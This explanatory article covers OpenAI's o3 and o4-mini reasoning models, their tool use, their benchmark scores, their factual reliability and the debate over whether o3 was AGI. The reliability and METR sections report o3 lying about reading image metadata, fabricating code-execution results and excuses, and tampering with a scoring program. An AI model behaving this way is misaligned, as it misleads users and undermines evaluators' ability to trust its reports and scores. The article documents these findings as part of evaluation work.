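# OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini: tool use inside reasoning, and the debate over whether o3 was AGI

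## How o3 and o4-mini came to use tools while reasoning

o3 and o4-mini are AI models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 16 April 2025. Both are reasoning models, meaning language models that write out a long stretch of working before they answer. OpenAI had trained them to search the web, run Python programs and manipulate images in the middle of that working, and then to carry on from the results. On launch day the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI with broad, human-level ability across cognitive tasks. People disagree about the exact definition, and much of the argument over Cowen's claim turns on it.

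This working is called the chain of thought. In it, a model can split a problem into parts, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. The company's first reasoning model, o1, appeared in preview in September 2024. Such models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rates the outcomes, and training makes behaviour that led to good scores more likely.

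A language model on its own can use only what it learned in training and what is in the conversation. Tool calls get around that limit by letting the model write a request, in a fixed format, to run a search, a program or an image operation. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result. OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling* describes the aim as connecting models to outside systems and to data they never saw in training.

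### From preview to release

OpenAI first showed o3 in December 2024. That version, o3-preview, differed from the model the company released in April 2025, and the difference matters for its test scores.

For a time, OpenAI planned to build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. "We will no longer ship o3 as a standalone model," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 12 February 2025, in a statement that the developer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced in *17 posts tagged "o3"*. GPT-5 was to be a single system that could use all of OpenAI's tools and reason at length when needed. Altman admitted that ChatGPT's menu of models had become a nuisance.

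On 4 April Altman changed his mind and promised o3 and o4-mini "in a couple of weeks" and GPT-5 "in a few months" (Willison, 2025). Engadget's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models are all about 'thinking with images'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had found a way to make GPT-5 much better than it first expected, that merging everything smoothly was harder than it had thought, and that it wanted enough computing capacity to meet the demand it expected. So OpenAI released o3 separately partly because GPT-5, which was meant to include it, was delayed.

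ChatGPT users on the paid Plus, Pro and Team plans got o3 and o4-mini on launch day, in place of o1 and o3-mini. Free users could try o4-mini, the smaller and cheaper model.

### The tool-use loop

OpenAI set out the mechanics for programmers in *Handling Function Calls with Reasoning Models* (2025). Without the code, they go like this:

1. The model receives the question together with a list of tools, each with a name, a plain description and the inputs it needs.
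2. The model begins its chain of thought. If the reasoning reaches a point where a tool would help, it writes a call, such as a request to search for a particular phrase.
3. The model stops. Ordinary software runs the search or the program and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model resumes with both its earlier reasoning and the new result available. It may answer, make another call, or drop its plan and try something else.
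5. Once the model writes an answer with no call in it, the loop is over.

"Deciding" to use a tool just means that the text the model generates at step 2 is a call. No person or separate program chooses when to make the call. Later calls often depend on earlier results, so the earlier reasoning has to stay in the record, and OpenAI's interface returns an error if a programmer leaves it out.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), illustrated the loop with a sample question about whether California would use more or less energy in the coming summer than in the previous one. o3 could not have answered this from memory in April 2025, because its training data did not cover even the summer of 2024. The data stopped at 31 May 2024, according to Willison's launch-day note, also titled *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025).

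The model therefore starts by searching for public utility data. If the results cover the wrong year, or only a small part of the state, it can reword the query and search again. Once it has usable figures, it writes Python code for a forecast, and the Python interpreter does the arithmetic. It makes another call to draw a graph, and its final answer explains the main factors behind the prediction. The user writes one sentence and doesn't specify any of the steps. But errors carry over from each step to the next, so a bad table from the first search will still produce a graph that looks fine.

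OpenAI showed a similar live run in its launch broadcast. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent*, describes o3 analysing a photo of a physics research poster from 2015, then searching the web on its own for more recent work and comparing the results. OpenAI picked the demonstration, and one good run is little evidence of how often the model chooses well.

The examples in the programmers' guide are more revealing because they include routine steps and a mistake. In one, OpenAI asked o4-mini for the internal IDs of every city that had hosted the Olympics in the past 20 years, and which of those cities had Olympic news in 2025. The model had a dummy lookup tool for the IDs and a web search. It made nine lookups and then nine searches, one call at a time. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model adjusted course late in the searches, deciding to leave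 out the Invictus Games because they are a separate event.

In another run, OpenAI asked which recent summer hosts had both a temperate climate and an ID beginning with a number. This time o4-mini left out Paris because it "hasn't hosted yet". Its training data, like o3's, ended before the Paris Games opened in July 2024. One search would have fixed the error, but o4-mini used its only two searches to check the climates of London and Tokyo, which were already ruled out because their IDs began with letters. A tool can correct a mistake only if the model uses it at the right point, and nothing in o4-mini's reasoning marked its belief about Paris as something to check.

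### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

That is why the timing of calls was worth training. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models when to use tools as well as how. Reinforcement learning can teach timing without anyone writing a rule about when to search. Suppose a model makes many attempts at a question that needs a recent figure. Attempts that include a well-placed search reach the right answer more often and so score better, and training makes searches in similar situations more likely.

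OpenAI has disclosed little about how it did this. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch, adds only that training used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. DeepLearning.AI's report on the release, *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*, lists the models' parameter counts, architectures, training datasets and training methods as undisclosed. OpenAI has not published the training tasks, the scoring rules or the size of any penalty for needless tool calls.

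OpenAI said it had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning the model does when answering by "an additional order of magnitude", roughly ten times, and still saw performance improve. Kahn reports that the training used about ten times the computing power that went into o1. OpenAI's sentence appears in a passage about reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the tenfold rise covers all of the training or only the reinforcement learning stage. The launch post gives no absolute figure for either.

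OpenAI hides the model's chain of thought, which adds to the difficulty for outsiders. In one example from OpenAI's guide, o4-mini produced 89 tokens (word fragments) in response to a simple follow-up question about city temperatures, and 64 of them were reasoning that the user could not read. Programmers can see each call the model makes to their own tools, and sometimes a short summary of the reasoning around it, but not the full reasoning that led to the call.

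### Thinking with images

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), a separate post on the image side of the launch, distinguished seeing a picture from reasoning with it. Given a photo, o3 and o4-mini could crop it, zoom in, rotate or flip it, or apply other simple processing, then look at the altered copy and continue reasoning from there. OpenAI stressed that the models did this without using a separate specialised model. This let users upload carelessly taken photos, such as ones with upside-down text or several physics problems on one page.

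Cropping a photo may give the model new information, even though the crop contains no pixel that the original lacked. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025), Willison guessed that the model takes in pictures at quite a low resolution, so that fine detail in a large photo is lost before the reasoning starts. His own photo measured 3,456 by 4,608 pixels, and one of o3's crops covered 900 by 800 of them, under 5% of the area. If the system shrinks every picture to the same width, that crop shows its patch nearly four times as finely as the full photo does, so the model receives detail that the camera recorded but the shrunken photo had lost.

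Willison's experiment shows the whole loop at work. He photographed the view from an outdoor bar in El Granada, a small town on the California coast, capturing a bit of road, a plain house and some hills. He switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and asked o3 to guess the location. The reasoning summary began by wrongly stating that the model could not see images and would have to rely on metadata. It then described the scene correctly, including the white picket fence, and named coastal California as a likely location. Next, o3 examined a car's number plate. It ran Python to get the size of the image, cropped to the car, judged that the plate looked Californian and cropped closer to check. It continued for nearly seven minutes and made 25 crops.

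o3 answered Cambria, about 200 miles away, and gave "Half Moon Bay–El Granada" as its second choice. The second guess is less impressive than it seems, because Willison later found that ChatGPT had given o3 his rough location, Half Moon Bay. He repeated the test with photos taken thousands of miles from where he was, in rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, after removing the location data that cameras embed in image files. o3's answers were again convincing, so it could locate photos without being told where the user was.

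Other people's tests gave similar results, with limits. Willison also reported the results of Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player who narrowly lost to o3 over five rounds of the location-guessing game. When Patterson planted false coordinates for suburban Bangkok in the file of a photo from the Andes, o3 noticed that they did not match the scene. But another user caught o3 reading the data embedded in an image and then lying about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* collected readers' trials and concluded that o3 did best on places where tourists take a lot of pictures. Its guess for one photo was off by 3,800 km.

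None of this isolates what the zooming contributed. Willison had impressive results from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which could not zoom at all, and he found 25 crops for one photo "a little performative". OpenAI's own list of limitations fits his transcript rather well. The company warned of three things:

- Excessively long reasoning, with redundant calls and image operations that add nothing.
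- Perception errors. A model can crop exactly the right region and still misread what is in it.
- Poor reliability. Repeated attempts at one problem may follow different visual routes, and some of those end in a wrong answer.

Redundant crops mostly waste time, but the perception errors seem the most serious of these problems for anyone relying on the models, because the steps before the mistake look sensible.

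### How much of this was a first

At launch, OpenAI claimed that its reasoning models could "for the first time" use and combine every tool within ChatGPT. Without the word "every", the claim would be false, because earlier reasoning models could already use some tools.

By then, ChatGPT had been running Python through Code Interpreter for about two years, with models that did not reason at length. Reasoning models had started to get tools too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 31 January 2025 describe o3-mini's use of web search as an early prototype. Some weeks later, Willison's *Demo of ChatGPT Code Interpreter running in o3-mini-high* confirmed Riley Goodside's discovery that o3-mini could now run Python in ChatGPT, so it could write code, test it and revise it until it worked. On 13 March, OpenAI announced Python data analysis for o1 and o3-mini in a post that LatestLY's *OpenAI o1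 and o3 Mini Now Offer Python-Powered Data Analysis in ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces.

Deep research is the harder case for OpenAI's claim. The company launched this ChatGPT feature on 2 February 2025, ten weeks before o3. A user posed a question and received a report with citations 5 to 30 minutes later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the underlying model was trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that required a browser and Python, and it learned to plan a series of steps, backtrack and react to what it found. The models launched in April used nearly the same mechanism. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* identifies the underlying model as an early version of o3 optimised for web browsing, so people had been using a version of o3 with tools since February, under another name.

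Deep research was a separate mode for long reports, at first available only to Pro subscribers and capped at 100 queries a month. In April, o3 and o4-mini brought the same kind of behaviour to general models that users could pick for any question. They could combine search, Python, file analysis and image generation within one line of reasoning, and typically answered in under a minute. They could also manipulate images as a step in their reasoning, which no earlier OpenAI product seems to have done. Willison wrote that o3 stood out for using tools inside the "thinking" phase. This distinguished it from ordinary ChatGPT as most people knew it, but deep research already worked that way.

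The claim also applied only to ChatGPT. Developers who used o3 through the API, which connects OpenAI's models to other software, could add their own tools from the first day, but OpenAI's built-in search and code interpreter were not yet available there. OpenAI later announced in *New tools and features in the Responses API* that o3 and o4-mini could call tools within their chain of thought when used through the API.

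### Withdrawal

Neither model is still available in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice before removing o4-mini on 13 February 2026. Paying users still had o3 as an option in their settings, but on 28 May OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in 90 days, on 26 August.

OpenAI has been slower to remove the models from its API. Its shutdown schedule, *Deprecations*, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and no longer lists the model among upcoming removals. o3 is deprecated, which in OpenAI's usage means that developers can still call it until a set date, in this case 11 December 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. The original GPT-5, the system Altman once wanted to put o3 inside, also shuts down on 11 December.

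## What OpenAI reported and what outside testers found

OpenAI published many test scores when it released o3 and o4-mini, and several outside groups published their own results within a week. Newer models have since passed these scores, but the scores still matter here because people relied on them when arguing about whether o3 was AGI, and because some of the best-known ones came from o3-preview, a version OpenAI never released to the public.

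### The launch scores

OpenAI ran its tests at the "high" reasoning setting, so someone who picked plain o4-mini in ChatGPT was using a weaker configuration than the one in the charts. These are the main figures:

| Test | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths for strong US high-school students | o3 91.6%, o4-mini 93% |
| AIME 2025 | The next year's papers from the same competition | o3 88.9%, o4-mini 93% |
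| Codeforces | Programming contests, with a chess-style rating | o3 2706, o4-mini 2719 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in open-source software | o3 69.1%, o4-mini 68.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | o3 83.3%, o4-mini 81.4% |
| MMMU | University-level questions about charts, diagrams and other images | o3 82.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from experts in many subjects | o3 14.7%, or 24.3% with tools |
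| V* | Finding small details in large photos | 95.7% |

The GPQA scores come from a chart that OpenAI later published with its gpt-oss models. The Pulse, a newsletter, recorded the Codeforces and SWE-bench scores on launch day. AI Stats lists o4-mini's AIME scores, and OpenAI reported the V* result in its post on thinking with images. The other scores are from RankedAGI's *o3* page.

The Humanity's Last Exam figures are the least reliable and may not match OpenAI's launch chart. RankedAGI also lists o3 at 87.7% on GPQA, the score OpenAI announced for o3-preview in December 2024, so the site has mixed up the two versions at least once. The error overstates the released model's score. In December OpenAI had also reported 96.7% on AIME 2024, a Codeforces rating of 2727 and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for o3-preview, all higher than the released o3's scores four months later.

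The scores were still very good for April 2025. o3's Codeforces rating put it above 99% of human competitors, according to Buntz (2025) in *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors*. OpenAI's SWE-bench figure leaves out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems. With those included, the score would be between about 66%, if o3 had failed them all, and about 70%, if it had solved them all.

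OpenAI also reported that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks. Such tasks are closer to what most users care about than a maths competition is, but OpenAI didn't list the tasks or define a major error in its launch post.

Results on outside leaderboards were mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of them in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, a long review of the launch. o3 came first on most of the rankings run by the data company Scale AI, including its version of Humanity's Last Exam. On ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to defeat the models of the time, o3 got 3% and o4-mini 2%. Visual reasoning scores depended heavily on the test, since o3 got 95.7% on V*, which OpenAI had described as largely solved.

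### Scores with and without tools

The most eye-catching result at launch was o4-mini's 99.5% on AIME 2025, scored with access to a Python interpreter. o3 got 98.4% under the same conditions. When OpenAI let each model try every problem eight times and took the most common answer, both scored 100%.

Without Python, o3 scored 88.9% and o4-mini about 93%. Access to Python cut o3's error rate from 11.1% to 1.6%. Students sit the AIME without a calculator, which is a large part of what makes it hard. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers below 1,000 have some complicated property. A student must find a pattern that makes the counting manageable, while a model with Python can write a loop that checks every number. The model still has to understand the problem well enough to program it, but that is a different and often easier skill.

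OpenAI's launch post warned readers not to compare the Python scores with those of models that had no tools. Comparing o4-mini's 99.5% with a rival's unaided score would credit the model with work the interpreter did. The two AIME papers for a year also contain only 30 problems in total, so the gap between o3 and o4-mini without tools is little more than one problem.

Web search creates a different problem, since the answers to a test may be online. When OpenAI ran tests with browsing, it blocked websites where it had previously caught models cheating. It also had a separate reasoning model read every attempt and flag any page or file whose main purpose was to give the exact answer to that question, such as a leaked answer key. OpenAI marked flagged attempts as wrong. It allowed manuals, scholarly papers and other sources that a diligent person might consult, even if they contained the answer.

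These precautions seem sensible but incomplete. A blocklist covers only sites someone has already noticed, and the monitor has to classify pages by their main purpose. OpenAI added that outsiders might not be able to reproduce its browsing scores exactly, because ChatGPT and the API used different search engines.

OpenAI avoided the problem in some of its safety tests by reporting only results without browsing, as it did for a set of public hacking challenges whose solutions were available online. On an unpublished set of biology questions about practical laboratory know-how, browsing raised o3's score by 7% and did not raise o4-mini's. That is better evidence of what search adds than the jump on Humanity's Last Exam, because there was no published answer key for o3 to find.

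### ARC-AGI and the two versions of o3

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few before-and-after examples, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, looks for puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems.

ARC Prize's results for o3-preview attracted attention in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Using the prices OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, ARC Prize estimated that the 1,024-attempt run cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the 6-attempt run and about $5 to pay a person to solve one.

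Six days after the launch, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released models did much worse. The foundation had introduced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, in March 2025.

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | not tested |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | not tested |
| o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
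| o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 21% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 42% | 2.3% |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview. It used less computing power for each answer, could handle images, and had been tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but did not train the released o3 on ARC-AGI directly. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and ARC Prize had no version of o3-preview without the puzzle training to test. So it's unclear how much of the fall from 75.7% to 53% came from the lack of puzzle training and how much from the reduced computing power.

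The 53% score was still a strong result. ARC Prize wrote that ordinary reasoning models of the time tended to level off at about 30%, and called o3 at medium effort the strongest public model it had tested. The score may slightly understate o3's ability, because o3 returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong.

At high effort, missing answers became a much bigger problem. o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and got about 30 right. That is 82% of the puzzles it answered, which is close to o3-preview's score, but only 30% of the full set if it would have failed all the rest. ARC Prize found that early answers were more often correct, and that the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models also failed at lower settings. The 37 were therefore an easy sample. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 answered 15 of 120 puzzles and solved one. ARC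 Prize published the figures for openness, but kept them off its leaderboard and asked people not to report them as scores.

### FrontierMath

Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a test of original, research-level maths problems from the research institute Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Models can run Python while they work, and they submit each answer as a short program that software can check.

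In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on a math benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were scoring less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI published results for the released models on 18 April 2025, two days after they came out. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 scored about 10% and o4-mini between 15% and 19%.

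There are three likely reasons for the gap:

- OpenAI let the model work much harder in December. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, cites the company's research chief, Mark Chen, as attributing the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings".
- The released model was different. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised it for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.
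- Epoch AI had changed the set of problems in the meantime.

The computing budget probably explains most of the difference between the scores. Gülen points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which roughly matched Epoch AI's 10%. OpenAI had therefore not hidden the lower number, but no paying customer could reproduce the headline score.

People grew more suspicious because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's development, which became public only on the day it announced the record score. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI also has exclusive access to part of the problem set. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and the gap can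 be explained without that. But OpenAI's involvement is a good reason to put more weight on the test that Epoch AI ran itself.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose for all models, and their ranking stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So o3's original score of 10% probably understates what it could do, though not by enough to change the conclusions much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score on the corrected version's main set that month, at 87%.

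Oddly, the smaller o4-mini beat o3 on FrontierMath, the AIME and Codeforces. Mowshowitz found that it also beat o3 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and took the pattern as a hint that something was holding o3 back. o3 had a clear advantage in factual knowledge, where larger models usually do better.

### Factual reliability

OpenAI's least flattering results were in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* of 16 April 2025. (The current web copy is misdated 1 March 2024 and includes a section that OpenAI added in April 2026.) On PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people, o3 answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, about twice o1's 16%.

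OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more true claims and more false ones. Some arithmetic helps to check this. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, whatever is left over must be questions that the model declined to answer:

| PersonQA | o3 | o1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 47% | 36% |
| Wrong | 33% | 16% | 48% |
| Declined | 8% | 37% | 16% |
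| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 36% | 25% | 57% |

The assumption is reasonable. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI later broke down o4-mini's results on a similar test, SimpleQA, into 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% declined, which add up to 100%.

On these numbers o3 declined far less often than o1, as OpenAI had suggested, but it was also wrong more often when it did answer. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 92 and got 33 of those wrong, while o1 answered 63 and got 16 wrong. o3's knowledge wasn't necessarily worse, because o1 may have skipped the hardest questions, and attempting those would raise o3's error rate. o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so it seems to have known somewhat more and guessed much more. A user can't tell the guesses from the knowledge, so for most purposes this was a step backwards.

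The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions. o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, declining almost none, while o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong. When OpenAI launched the test, it found that two earlier reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than its ordinary models did. OpenAI suggested in *Introducing SimpleQA* that the reasoning models might be using their reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. o3 reasoned more but showed less of this caution, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that it needed more research to understand why.

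What training rewards may be part of the answer. OpenAI later argued that most tests rank models by accuracy alone, which favours guessing over admitting ignorance. In its comparison on SimpleQA, a smaller version of GPT-5 declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. Its accuracy was only two points lower than o4-mini's, and it made about a third as many errors.

Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, found that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code even though it had no tools. Human testers and AI agents held more than 1,000 conversations with the model. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT. Transluce also counted 352 cases in which the model invented detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. Mowshowitz reproduces the findings at length.

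In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number, and it gave a number divisible by 3. When challenged, o3 claimed to have checked the number with a Python maths library and presented made-up output. It then blamed the error on a typing mistake and said it had lost the real prime through a clipboard glitch.

Transluce's counts don't measure rates in everyday use, because its testers were looking for odd behaviour and ChatGPT normally gave o3 a real interpreter. o1 and o3-mini made similar claims, and OpenAI's reasoning models made them more often than its other models did. Transluce guessed that training which rewards only correct final answers may encourage blind guessing, and that pretending to run code might have improved accuracy on some training problems. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI could test it.

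Users complained about the same tendency. One user Mowshowitz quotes said o3 was brilliant 75% of the time and that the other 25% made him doubt it. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, Mowshowitz said he still used o3 for most of his queries because it could do so much from a single request.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, used tasks closer to real work. It timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then ran AI models on the same tasks. From the results it estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. On launch day, METR published time horizons of about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 minutes for o4-mini. The models themselves might finish such tasks much faster.

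Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model less than two months old, had a horizon of 54 minutes on the same updated tasks, according to METR staff in the discussion under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*. METR's long-run trend had horizons doubling about every seven months, so going from 54 minutes to o3's 90 should have taken about five months. METR's staff considered o3's lead over the trend statistically significant.

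Readers fairly objected that METR had let o3 and o4-mini use up to 16 million tokens on a task, against 2 million for Claude. A METR staff member replied that earlier models had stopped improving well before their limit, so a larger allowance probably wouldn't have helped Claude much, though METR was checking this again. Readers also objected that o3 had done worse than some other models on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A reply to *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* pointed out that only five of the almost 200 tasks used to estimate the time horizon came from RE-Bench.

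A more serious limit is that software can score most of METR's tasks automatically, and AI companies can most easily train their models on tasks of this kind. One METR employee expected slower progress on messier, more realistic work, and said the gap between well-defined tasks and work on METR's own code was growing.

METR caught o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of all its attempts, for example by tampering with the program that scored it. METR counted successful cheats as failures.

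METR had 15 days for its tests. It worked mainly with earlier versions of the models and saw only some of OpenAI's internal results. Mowshowitz thought this was clearly too little time and that METR's time horizon estimates were probably too low, since testers often find better ways to set up a model as they get to know it. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it cautioned that tests on a finished model can give only limited assurance of safety.

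## Tyler Cowen's claim and the replies of April 2025

Cowen, who blogs on a huge range of subjects, made his case for o3 in a few lines. "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote on launch day in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* He made three claims:

1. People can judge for themselves. They should ask o3 lots of questions, then ask how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.
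2. Benchmarks don't settle the matter. Cowen waved them away with "blah blah blah" and suggested that AGI might be like pornography, which he knows when he sees. (The line comes from Potter Stewart, a US Supreme Court judge, in a 1964 obscenity case.) Cowen added that he had now seen it.
3. AGI isn't much of a social event. People will take a long time to learn to use it properly. Cowen didn't expect securities prices to move much either, because investors had already priced in rapid progress.

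Cowen's case for calling o3 AGI therefore rested on the experience of using it. In the post, he did not specify any ability or score that a system needs to qualify, and so gave no further argument to readers who tried o3 and were unimpressed.

He had already explained at more length why AGI might change little at first. In February, Cowen (2025) argued in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that human bottlenecks would hold AI back. If AI came up with good ideas for drugs ten times as fast but regulators still approved drugs at the old rate, patients wouldn't get ten times as many. Electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread, and Cowen expected AI to spread faster than that but still slowly. He guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Over 30 years that would make the economy about 16% larger than otherwise, but many people might not notice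 the difference from one year to the next.

Cowen's position is consistent, but it removes one way of checking his claim. If AGI can arrive without moving markets or changing daily life, calm markets after 16 April are not evidence for or against his claim.

A day later, in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI*, he conceded that o3 got things wrong and that people could trick it, typically with questions that humans find quite simple. He also didn't mind if readers refused to call it AGI. But he still wrote that on "a vast array of topics and methods" o3 "wipes the floor with the humans", and that it did so "pretty much across the board", which is close to his original claim without the word AGI.

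This time Cowen gave examples. He pointed readers to three questions:

- Why is the prose of the Chilean novelist Roberto Bolaño so electrifying?
- Why do early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than his late ones?
- How will Trump's trade policy affect Knoxville, Tennessee?

Cowen wrote that even human experts have trouble doing as well as o3 on these. He had talked to the man at the centre of the Burliuk market.

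### Recognising AGI on sight

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, replied the next day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He objected that Cowen had ignored every existing definition of AGI, including the classic one, which is roughly AI that can do anything cognitive a human can. He added that Cowen hadn't engaged with Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel or Peter Voss, whom Marcus credits with coining the term. Voss also objected to Cowen's claim.

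The lack of a definition doesn't defeat Cowen's claim, since people recognise many things they can't define. Marcus also pointed out that Cowen never explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not, and that objection is harder to answer.

In February, as Marcus notes, Cowen had compared papers written by deep research to the work of a good PhD-level research assistant. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so anyone judging by impressions could have declared AGI then. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's review thought o3's answers on Bolaño and Burliuk weren't much better than what Claude 3.5 Sonnet or even GPT-4 could have produced.

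The answer to Cowen's question about expectations also depends on who held them and when. Another reader joked that people shown o3 in 2015 would have rioted. Mowshowitz concluded that o3 was definitely not AGI "by 2025 definitions". When he asked his readers, a slim majority agreed with him and the rest were torn.

Some users reacted as Cowen had. Chelsea Sierra Voss, who worked at OpenAI and so had a stake in the product, wrote that he was right and that o3 was a step change, though she did not call it AGI herself. She said o1 had felt like a peer, whereas o3 was like an intimidatingly smart friend with a PhD in whatever she asked about. She had spent five minutes asking it how to get over a cold faster and learned 15 things.

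Mena Fleischman liked the tool use but wrote "I don't feel the agi yet". To Fleischman, o3 felt like o1 with several relevant search results added to every prompt. Users could have added those results themselves, but they wouldn't have bothered each time. Voss had also been struck by how many sources o3 looked up, but came away with a very different impression of the model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took this kind of disagreement as evidence against judging AGI on sight. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil on 1 May, they contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could tell for certain whether it worked. People who looked at o3 saw anything from a step change to a marginal improvement.

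Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that people were thinking about different kinds of work. A model that finds and combines sources is already very useful to someone who writes about many subjects. It is less useful for booking travel, where errors cost money. They noted that nobody had yet released a good AI agent for this seemingly trivial task. They agreed with Cowen that AGI would not be an event, and concluded that declaring that AGI had arrived had no consequences for businesses or governments.

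In his February essay, Cowen argued that much of AI's extra intelligence would go to waste when it worked with humans, and he told readers that they weren't smart enough to notice directly how much better o5 would be than o3. This doesn't strictly contradict his April claim, because a person can tell that someone else is cleverer without knowing by how much. But it suggests that impressions become a poor guide at around o3's level, and Cowen relied on his impressions of o3 in April.

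### What Cowen's questions could show

Answering all three questions well takes wide knowledge and the ability to find and combine the right details. Mowshowitz pointed out that o3 was strongest at this kind of question because it could search. He found the answers detailed and well referenced, but basically obvious. He thought someone who knew the subject, or took the time to learn it, could have written them with "workmanlike" effort. He asked what range of tasks "across the board" was supposed to cover.

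That is a substantial concession to Cowen. Hardly anyone knows about all three of Chilean fiction, the market for Burliuk's paintings and the economy of eastern Tennessee, and a person starting from scratch would need far longer than o3 did. The ability to give workmanlike answers on nearly any subject, on demand, is a kind of generality that no individual human has.

David Khoo, a commenter, compared Cowen to Garry Kasparov after Kasparov lost to the chess computer Deep Blue. Khoo thought that o3 had overtaken Cowen in the narrow areas where Cowen considered himself strong, and that this was completely different from general intelligence. The comparison understates o3's range, since Deep Blue could only play chess. But Khoo was right that Cowen's sample was narrow. Cowen had picked questions that interested him, and o3 might have done worse on someone else's.

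The answers are also hard to check, because a question about why prose is electrifying has no answer key and a forecast for Knoxville takes months to test. Cowen judged the answers himself, knowing which ones came from o3.

One of Mowshowitz's readers checked a source in the Burliuk answer. o3 had written that people reportedly used some of the early canvases to patch chicken coops at a country house outside Kyiv. According to the page it linked to, tenants at a country house had let chickens damage the paintings. The error is small, but few readers would have caught it. It fits OpenAI's finding that o3 gave wrong answers to a third of the company's test questions about people.

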